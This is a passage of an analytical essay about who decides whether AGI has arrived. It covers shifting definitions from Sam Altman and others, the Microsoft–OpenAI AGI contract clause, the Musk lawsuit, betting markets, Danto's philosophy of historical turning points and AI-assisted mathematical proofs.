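A month later he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", as TIME reported. OpenAI described progress on a five-level scale, and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". In the same interview he admitted that his early forecast of AGI by 2025 had been "totally random", according to NDTV's *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025). Yet in a blog post that month he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally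 understood it", which assumes the term has a fairly settled meaning. When rumours spread that OpenAI had already succeeded, he replied on 20 January that it had not built AGI and told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

In August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (reprinted by Newsio). He said that companies and individuals define it differently, and that one definition, AI that can do a significant amount of the world's work, is unstable because work keeps changing. He also said GPT-5 did not meet his own definition because it could not keep learning by itself. Fortune (2025) reported a similar retreat by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In April he had predicted AGI within three to five years, but he was now urging Silicon Valley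 to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

That December, Altman proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said in an interview quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He lowered the standard most clearly here, because his proposal left out the ability to keep learning, which he had treated as essential in August. He also said "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter had defined AGI in 2018.

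In February 2026 Altman went further, telling Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he called this a "spiritual" statement and said AGI would still need many "medium-sized breakthroughs", according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Forbes that he did not think anyone was close to AGI and that it was not up to him or Altman to declare it, Gizmodo reported.

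On 30 August 2026, the Japanese news site Ledge.ai (2026) reported that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system it could call AGI by the end of the year. Before Astra's launch, he also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" in the Sources podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age quotes him as saying in the same episode that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance. On 3 September, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

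Altman has consistently preferred a scale to a yes-or-no answer. In November 2024 he said the question "is it AGI or is it not?" had become too coarse as AI got closer to AGI. That is a sensible way to treat a vague term, but he kept answering the question. He said in January 2025 that OpenAI had not built AGI, in December that it had, and in February 2026 that it basically had, before taking that back. He did not tie these answers to one definition, so nobody could tell whether the models had improved or the standard had changed.

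He also had reasons to move the standard in either direction. The prospect of AGI helps OpenAI raise money, while Beebom reports that many analysts thought he was playing AGI down to get out of the company's exclusive partnership with Microsoft. Neither motive shows that a particular statement was insincere.

### Superintelligence as the new goal

As Altman played down AGI, he put superintelligence in its place. In his January 2025 blog post, he wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which he expected to speed up scientific discovery and make people much richer. Later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he listed "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" as what OpenAI was trying to build.

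Other companies adopted the word "superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, says it is pursuing superintelligence that serves humans, according to Windows Central. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs a year later.

The standard moves sideways when a company keeps its definition of AGI but attaches the old hopes and fears about it to another word, such as "superintelligence." This makes earlier predictions harder to check. If AGI arrives and little changes, anyone who predicted it would transform the world can say the transformation was always going to come with superintelligence.

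In December 2025, Altman defined superintelligence as a system that could do a better job as US president, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory than any person could, even one with help from AI. This standard is demanding because the human competitor also gets AI. It would also be hard to test, since no country is likely to make an AI system president. By September 2026 he was describing a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", which has no obvious point of arrival.

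Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, which is a higher standard. For them AGI may still be years away, while Altman thinks it has already gone by.

### Forrester's "barely competent" AGI

Forrester called Astra AGI in September 2026, based on a definition it had published thirteen months earlier. It had defined AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Forrester had also predicted that the first of four stages, "competent AGI", would arrive between 2026 and 2030.

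Keeping to a published definition is better than inventing one after a launch, but Forrester's was not very demanding. A system can reach Forrester's first stage of AGI without meeting its general definition, because the definition requires autonomous action across domains, while the first stage requires only effective work in one domain under close supervision.

Forrester concludes that Astra meets its definition, but puts it "just barely" over the threshold on two of the three criteria. Its best evidence was that Astra wrote its own software tools while playing ARC-AGI-3. Astra's learning lasted only for a single run and depended on OpenAI's harness. For collaboration, the first stage requires a system to clarify goals through conversation, which Forrester says today's models already do, "if unreliably". Forrester also says the first stage came a year earlier than anybody thought possible,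 although its own forecast began in 2026.

Forrester in turn accuses independent critics of pushing the standard for AGI up towards superintelligence. Its example is Gary Marcus, who helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but now judges systems by ten requirements he set out in a bet. Forrester says several of those requirements look more like superintelligence. Marcus's use of a second, harder standard does not by itself prove the accusation. If he agreed to the bet before seeing Astra's results, he did not change his standard because of them.

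### Checking the date

A useful test of whether a revision is honest is whether someone stated the new standard before seeing the result. ARC Prize passes because it warned about perfect scores at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, well before Astra's result. Forrester also passes, though its definition is weak. Altman's December 2025 proposal fails because he asked people to lower the standard for models that already existed.

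Someone who has published several definitions can pass the test more easily by choosing among them later. The test can also be too strict, because some flaws in a standard only become visible when a machine meets it, as with chess. Anyone who revises a standard late should explain what the old one failed to measure, apply the same reason to earlier results, and say what would count next time. Altman has done the last of these for superintelligence, so if OpenAI announces that it has built one, people can check the announcement against the definition he gave in December 2025.

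## When a contract, a court or a bet needs a yes or a no

A reader can leave open whether AGI has arrived, but a company that owes a partner a share of its revenue until then has to decide whether to make the next payment. Similarly, a court has to decide whether a claim succeeds, and whoever settles a bet has to decide which side to pay.

People can settle a contract, a lawsuit or a bet about AGI without finding the true boundary of a vague term. They can name someone to decide, and they can set in advance what happens if nobody can tell. In a lawsuit, the burden of proof determines what happens then, so a claimant who cannot show that a system is AGI loses, even if the other side cannot show that it isn't. These arrangements produce an answer, but they also give people a reason to want it early or late.

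### The 2019 licence

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal excluded AGI. According to The Decoder, which summarises reporting by The Information, the exclusion was meant to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up with a single profit-seeking company.

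The announcement, which Brockman signed, described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". That is a much higher standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, published a year earlier, so the licence would have lasted far longer under the 2019 description.

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had six members in 2023, was to decide whether the company had attained AGI. If it decided that OpenAI had, VentureBeat reported, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover the AGI. An early finding would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology, while Microsoft gained from every year of delay. But OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, so the clause was more useful to it as a threat than as a way out of the deal. Neither company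 seems to have worried much at first, and The Information reported that "everyone laughed at" the clause.

Microsoft had the most to lose if OpenAI's board found that AGI had been reached. It had no seat on the board, but it helped to choose the people who would make that decision. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them newly released in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, including text messages from November 2023, when the board had just fired Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, commented on candidates for a new board, and Scott gave one a "strong strong no". GeekWire does not suggest that they had the AGI clause in mind.

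### The $100 billion profit test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the new agreement added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to The Information (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

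The word "ability" matters because a test based on profits already earned could have taken many years to pass. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. According to a later report by The Information, which The Decoder also summarises, OpenAI's board would have to determine only that the system could earn the money. The test was therefore a business forecast, and Microsoft had the right to approve the method behind it.

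Microsoft still gained from a late finding that AGI had arrived, but the test gave it some protection against an early one, because its exclusive rights would last until OpenAI could plausibly pay its investors in full. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had remarked in 2019 that the cap on investors' profits was larger than 90% of public companies. A cap that high did little to restrain investors, and when the companies reused it to define AGI, it put AGI a long way off.

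Outsiders never saw the contract, and the reports about it partly conflict. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's say over the method, unless the board kept its original power alongside the profit test. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

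OpenAI and Microsoft bargained over the clause in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm. Microsoft could refuse because its 2019 investment gave it approval rights over major decisions. It wanted the clause removed and its rights extended beyond 2030, while OpenAI wanted to pay Microsoft less than the existing 20% of its revenue. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI and that Nadella was sceptical. Both men's forecasts suited their own companies, though they may well have been sincere.

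The negotiators also discussed replacing "AGI" in the clause with "artificial superintelligence". That would have benefited Microsoft by delaying the trigger, but it would not have made the trigger any easier to recognise.

### The expert panel

The October 2025 agreement moved the final decision from OpenAI's board to the independent panel of experts. OpenAI still had to declare AGI first, and the terms it published mention no way for Microsoft or the panel to start the process.

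Much less now depended on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. A finding by the panel that AGI had arrived would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The research rights were due to expire in 2030 anyway, so a finding at the end of 2029 would have ended them about a year early. The revenue share had no published end date except the panel's finding. If the rate was still 20%, Microsoft received $2 billion of every $10 billion in revenue, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to want AGI verified soon.

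One term gave Microsoft a reason to want an early declaration. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, which the older contract had reportedly forbidden until 2030. But until OpenAI declared AGI, the new contract limited the computing power Microsoft could use for any models it built towards that goal with OpenAI's technology. The limits were well above what companies used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably mattered less to Microsoft than the revenue.

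The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how the contract defined AGI. The article argues that AGI had become a label the two companies could apply or withdraw. That is too strong if the panel was independent, since OpenAI could no longer apply the label alone. But outsiders could not predict or check the panel's decision.

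OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The definition was secret, so outsiders could learn little about AGI from this. But the companies also confirmed that the revenue share was continuing, so the panel could not have verified AGI by then. Altman had said in interviews that OpenAI had built AGI, but his remarks had not been enough to meet the contract's requirements.

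### Fixed dates instead of AGI

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies replaced the trigger with dates. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue, but the payments end in 2030 and their total is capped. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI's announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the words "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" that the clause no longer applied.

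The contract no longer favors either company depending on when AGI arrives. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments by convincing a panel that it had reached AGI, and in return the payments got a cap and a final year. Microsoft lost its exclusivity but no longer had to worry about a finding of AGI. The immediate reason for the new deal was commercial and had little to do with how capable the models were. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI planned to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared that this would breach the existing contract.

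Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era just over four months after the trigger disappeared. By then he could call Astra AGI without having to put the claim to experts or starting a dispute over billions of dollars. He evidently saw the connection, since he himself mentioned at the briefing that the trigger was gone, according to an account Siegler quotes.

The dispute over Amazon explains the new contract well enough, and Altman had made similar claims while the old terms were in force, so the timing does not show that OpenAI had been waiting for the clause to be removed. The timing also does not make Brockman's statement more reliable, because although he no longer had a contractual motive to declare AGI, there was also no longer a panel that could reject the claim.

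### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The 2019 licence also gave an outsider a reason to argue that AGI had arrived. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with its leaders, sued the company in a California state court in February 2024. His complaint alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. It drew on the "Sparks" paper by Microsoft's own researchers, although they had called GPT-4 an incomplete version of AGI. Musk dropped the case that June and filed a broader one in federal court in August.

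OpenAI's April 2025 answer in the federal case opens by describing the company's mission, and there OpenAI (2025) defines AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". This definition leaves out autonomy and economic value, which are both in the charter, and doesn't specify how many tasks the system must do better than humans. Read literally, it would cover a chess program. The loose wording did little harm in an introduction, but it could have helped Musk if the court had needed to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI.

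The court hearing Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI did not need to decide whether any of the company's models was AGI, because its founders could have broken a promise about money and control either way. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that by the time of the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk was seeking up to $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes his central accusation, that the two men "stole a charity".

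Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The Information described AGI as ever-present in the trial but hardly discussed directly. In May the jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict does not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI.

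### Prediction markets

People who bet on AGI cannot leave the question out, so somebody has to write down what would count. Some questions depend on tests. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a long-running question about the first general AI system requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and sound, with judges who are trying to expose it
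- control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions
- score at least 75% in every subject of a large set of exam questions, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

An executive's opinion does not meet any of these conditions, so neither Huang's post nor Brockman's briefing could have settled the question. The conditions are clear, but they make the answer depend on a few particular tests. Metaculus requires a system to pass all of its tests, so a system could transform office work and still not count as AGI because it failed the model car test.

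The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have offered real-money contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a certain date that it has achieved AGI. This avoids having to define AGI, but the price measures what traders expect OpenAI to say. It can rise because a new model is impressive, or because OpenAI's executives have become more willing to use the word.

Brockman's briefing is a hard case for such contracts because he spoke as OpenAI's president at an official event but presented his verdict as a personal view. His words would probably satisfy a rule that accepts a statement by any senior executive, but probably not one that requires an official company announcement. Traders who thought they were betting on AI progress could therefore win or lose because of a clause about who speaks for OpenAI. People inside the company would also have an advantage, since they can know about an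 announcement in advance or make it themselves.

### A bet on ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found a way to bet on the same disagreement without having to agree on what AGI means. In December 2024 they listed ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately
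2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
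9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. Convert proofs from ordinary mathematical language into a form that software can check

AI has to do the three prize-level tasks with little or no human involvement. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Unless Brundage also values the publicity, the bet is worthwhile for him only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%.

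Marcus agreed to these tasks about 20 months before Astra came out, so he did not choose them in response to it. But Forrester is right that the list is demanding. Only seven of the tasks are below prize level, so even if AI can do all seven, Brundage needs it to do at least one of the other three.

The bet has more than a year to run, and events in 2026 have helped Brundage. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that AI can do the video game task, although the benchmark's games are much simpler than most commercial ones. AI systems have also helped turn difficult proofs into a form that software can check, but the bet requires them to do this for arbitrary proofs from the literature.

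The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could matter most, because it is a candidate for the discovery task. Marcus and Brundage provided for a panel of judges, which would probably have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics counts as a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, given that there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and how much human involvement counts as "little". Franzen reported that people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies in that month's work, which counts against Brundage.

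### Triggers that avoid the word AGI

A calendar date needs the least judgement. No expert has to confirm that 2030 has ended, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can bring the date forward by making an announcement. But the date stays fixed whatever happens before then. If a model in 2028 made OpenAI's technology vastly more valuable, the payments and the licence would continue as written, even though the original clause was meant to deal with that possibility.

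A target date can measure progress only if the target event is also defined. The Decoder reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. OpenAI will therefore be able to choose what counts as success when the date arrives.

A test based on a measured quantity can respond to events. Nadella suggested that the real test of AGI would be the world economy growing by 10% a year. Statistical agencies publish that figure, and no AI company controls it. However, the figure would arrive long after the technology, and somebody would still have to show that AI had caused the growth. Computing power, which the 2025 agreement used to limit Microsoft's models, can be counted before training begins. It is only a rough guide to ability, because better methods let developers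 build a stronger model with the same computing power.

Safety frameworks use thresholds for particular abilities. OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model to get that rating. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The rating affected who could use the model and when, but Brockman's statement that AGI had arrived did not.

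This kind of threshold works better than "AGI" because it specifies one dangerous ability and ties it to suitable precautions. A model can be "Critical" for cybersecurity and poor at everything else. Evaluators can also test something definite, such as whether the model can break into a network by itself. They still have to judge whether the network was "well-protected", how much human help is too much, and whether a model that failed might have succeeded with a better harness.

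OpenAI also decides whether its own products meet the threshold, much as its board was once supposed to decide on AGI, but its incentives have reversed. A finding of AGI could have freed the company from obligations to Microsoft, while a "Critical" rating delays sales and restricts customers. OpenAI is therefore somewhat more credible when it gives a model the rating, although the label also advertises the model's power. A decision not to give the rating deserves more scrutiny. No outside body had to approve OpenAI's judgement before Astra's release. Constantin notes that the US review was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release.

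## Turning points named at the time and turning points recognised later

Two companies can appoint a panel to decide whether AGI has arrived, but historians will decide later whether an era began. Brockman guessed how those historians would date AGI. In 1962, the philosopher Arthur Danto explained why nobody can know at the time that an era has begun.

### Danto's narrative sentences

The Thirty Years War began in 1618, after Protestant rebels threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a window of Prague Castle. Nobody in 1618 could have said that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew that the war would last thirty years. Danto called such statements narrative sentences, which describe an event by referring to something later. Similarly, nobody present when Isaac Newton was born could have described the event as the birth of a famous scientist.

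Danto argued that better information would not have helped them. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything the moment it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it all down. The chronicler's entry for that day in Prague would be complete and accurate, but it could not mention a thirty-year war. Historians can judge an event's importance because they come later. According to *Danto's Dialectic*, he wanted to show that the conditions sceptics treat as barriers to historical knowledge are what make it possible.

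Terms such as "turning point", "decisive" and "seminal" implicitly refer to later events. Van den Akker (2025), in *Knowledge and Narrative*, quotes the philosopher Louis Mink, who wrote that only in retrospective stories are "battles decisive, and ideas seminal".

In September 2026, the ideal chronicler could have recorded whether Astra was the first system to meet a stated definition of AGI, but not that "Astra began the AGI era", because that is a narrative sentence. The claim that people will look back on Astra as the first AGI also depends on what they will mean by "AGI".

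*What did Danto show?* (Northcott, 2026) gives two reasons why someone with full information can miss an event's importance. One is that its importance depends on what happens later. When an animal population splits in two, biologists can't tell for many generations whether a new species has begun. The other is that people lack the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils without noticing the scored rocks and stranded boulders that glaciers had left. He later wrote that the evidence was as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house. Both reasons apply to AGI, because later researchers may care most about some feature of today's models that nobody yet has a word for.

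Northcott argues that these difficulties are common in science and that Danto was wrong to treat them as unique to history. He also thinks they matter little in practice, because everyone knows that an explanation has to wait if the facts are not yet settled. That is reasonable for scientists, who can wait, but schools and companies have to plan before anyone knows whether an era has begun.

People can still try to see the present as history. The philosopher David Carr thinks we constantly try to see our own actions as a storyteller would, which is close to what Brockman did at his briefing. Van den Akker objects that people in the middle of events lack the storyteller's knowledge of the consequences. Brockman could imagine how a historian would judge Astra, but he had none of the later evidence a historian would use.

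### A test on two million cables

Danto's argument rules out certainty, but contemporaries might still guess well. The fall of the Berlin Wall looked historic at once and still does. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) measured how often such guesses are right, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department stored between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy.

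Risi and colleagues used 22 pieces of information attached to each cable, such as its secrecy and whether it was for the president's attention, to estimate how important it had seemed when it was sent. Two historians who knew the period decided how much each piece should count. As a stand-in for Danto's chronicler, the team also trained a machine-learning model on the cables of 1973 to 1978, using their text, everything recorded about them, and which ones historians had later chosen. They then tested how well it could pick out the historic cables of 1979.

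| Cables from 1979 | Importance as marked at the time | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Picked as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Picked correctly | 17 | 27 |
| Picked wrongly | 753 | 173 |
| Historic cables missed | 151 | 141 |

Cables picked using the diplomats' markings were about 40 times as likely as the average cable to enter the official record. Even so, about 98% of the picks were wrong, because only 168 of more than 320,000 cables that year were included. In an easier test with equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, the markings separated the two groups well.

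The model made fewer false alarms but missed nearly as many historic cables. One cable it ranked very low was part of a review of a policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and looked like routine administration, but scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. Some of the model's false alarms may have been reasonable, since 83 of the 173 were about the same subjects as its correct picks. If those counted as correct, more than half of its picks would be right.

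Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", though their results also show that people can predict something about history. The sociologist Emily Erikson pointed out in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) that the official record reflects the judgement of a few historians. A diplomat who marks a cable urgent is not quite claiming to be making history, since they may need a reply that night about something everyone will forget within a month.

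The arithmetic still applies to AI. Suppose that 100 model launches include two real turning points, and that an observer spots both but also mistakes one in ten of the others for turning points. About 10 of the observer's 12 or so announcements will be wrong. Contemporaries may do better at making a long list of candidates. Scientific American reports that a version of the model tuned to make such a list could discard 96% of the cables and keep 80% of the historic ones. Similarly, someone writing in 2026 would be safer naming twenty AI events that might matter than choosing one.

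### Seven events in AI

AI has a short history, but people's views of its main events have already changed.

| Event | What people said at the time | The later view | Who formed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | The US Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious | An ancestor of today's neural networks | Researchers, after neural networks revived |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Newsweek called the match "The Brain's Last Stand" | A landmark in chess with little influence on later methods | AI researchers |
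| AlexNet, 2012 | Some specialists were astonished, but few others noticed | The start of the deep-learning boom | Researchers, then journalists |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | News around the world | Also China's "Sputnik moment" | Kai-Fu Lee, an investor |
| Transformer paper, 2017 | A better method for machine translation | The basis of most large language models | AI companies and journalists |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | A free "research preview" | The start of the boom in generative AI | Users, journalists and rival companies |
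| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | "AI's Sputnik moment" | Not settled | Marc Andreessen, an investor, gave it the name |

The perceptron's reputation has changed twice. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a program that learned, after about fifty attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not do certain basic tasks, and the report came to look mistaken. Since 2012 it has looked more like early recognition of the method that eventually worked. Later events changed what people could truthfully say about the 1958 demonstration.

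AlexNet shows that people with a good measure can sometimes recognise a turning point quickly. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built this neural network at the University of Toronto. In a 2012 contest to name the objects in photographs, with five guesses for each photograph, its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. That October, Yann LeCun, another neural-network researcher, told colleagues at a conference that it was a turning point for computer vision. He was right, and he limited his claim to the field in which he could judge the result.

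In 2017, eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. They reported better translations from English into German and French, and planned to try their design on images, sound and video. The paper won none of the best-paper awards at that year's main machine-learning conference. Few people outside the field paid attention to it until ChatGPT, which runs on a transformer, led them to ask where the technology had come from.

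OpenAI's staff had been thinking mostly about what their models could do, and they did not expect much of ChatGPT, whose underlying technology was not new. In the second week after its release, Altman warned that it gave "a misleading impression of greatness". ChatGPT was a turning point mainly because anyone could now use a language model by talking to it, and more than a million people signed up within five days.

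OpenAI and Google therefore underestimated two of the most important events on the list, while the Navy overestimated another. A developer's modesty is no better a guide to an event's importance than its boasting, so Brockman's confidence about Astra is weak evidence either way.

These seven cases can't show how often people are right, because all seven are still famous. A fair test would include events that people hailed and then forgot. Most histories of AI now barely mention the University of Reading's announcement, in June 2014, of a "milestone in computing history" after a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy persuaded a third of the judges in a Turing test that it was human.

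### "Sputnik moment"

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The Communist Party newspaper *Pravda* reported it briefly the next day and gave it a triumphant front page only on 6 October, once the foreign reaction was clear. President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not make him any more worried about national security. Sputnik became a turning point largely because of what Americans did next, such as founding NASA and spending heavily on science education. People who call an event a "Sputnik moment" are therefore claiming that a rival's success shocked a country into action, which nobody can know until the country has acted.

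Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invests in Chinese technology companies, had some of that evidence when he applied the phrase to AlphaGo in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months after Ke's defeat, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The timing fits Kai-Fu Lee's account, but the government had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, a year before Ke's defeat, so AlphaGo may have sped up a policy that was already under way.

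The investor Marc Andreessen used the phrase much sooner. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and six days later, just before technology shares fell sharply, he called it "AI's Sputnik moment". He could not know how the United States would respond, so his remark was a forecast and perhaps a call to action. The later evidence is hard to interpret. American companies spent enormous sums on AI, but OpenAI and its partners had announced their $500 billion Stargate project on 21 January, before the alarm about DeepSeek. Chinese developers did not overtake the leading American ones, and in November 2026 a DeepSeek model was still far behind them on ARC-AGI-3.

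Both men invest in AI and gain when governments treat it as a race. That does not make them wrong, but Lee's version includes events that readers can check.

### Proofs with a date

Some milestones in mathematics can be recognised without hindsight. The ideal chronicler could have written "Somebody proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026" that same month, because a proof's validity does not depend on later events.

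The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof. He guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that support the proof-checking software Lean endorsed the result the next day.

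Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis. That is a much smaller job than reading the proof, which has about 17 million lines.

Even a milestone of this kind can have more than one date if the problem has more than one version. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that this can happen with no outside force. Anyone giving the date on which AI "solved Navier–Stokes" should specify the version so that others can check the date.

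Such a date does not settle what the proof will lead to. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), published the day after Alpöge's announcement, called the result "as historic as it gets". The writer, Alberto Romero, anticipated the complaint that people say this about everything, and replied that AI does keep setting records, such as the biggest stock-market flotation and now a proof of what many mathematicians considered their most important open problem. Anyone can confirm a record today by comparing it with the past, but even a long list of records can't establish the prediction that the proof will change everything.

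### Is solving problems the point?

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the use of famous problems as milestones for AI. Terence Tao published their statement as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

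They argue that when a person solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. AI companies can now rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing the earlier work they drew on. A stream of statements marked true or false could then "destroy fertile ground". More than 7,000 people had signed within a week.

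The medallists have a good reply to any sceptic who says mathematicians changed their standard once machines began to solve the famous problems they had prized. A human proof normally came with an argument that other people could learn from, so it made sense to reward the proof and assume that understanding would follow. That assumption fails for a proof nobody can read, but this is no reason to doubt earlier human solutions. The preference for understanding is also much older than the AI results. Gowers (2026) notes in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that he described it in an essay 25 years ago.

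Tim Gowers is a Fields medallist himself and agrees that AI has brought mathematics to a crisis. He also accepts that people learn from problems they don't solve. He remembers trying and failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, but discovering patterns in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later. He declined to sign because mathematicians want different things. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems, so for them a proof of the Riemann hypothesis achieves the goal itself. He did not want to suggest that this second group has the wrong temperament.

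Other replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded output. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at producing output. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, including one whose proof spans thousands of pages. If famous problems turn out to be fairly easy for machines, he would count that as a discovery in itself.

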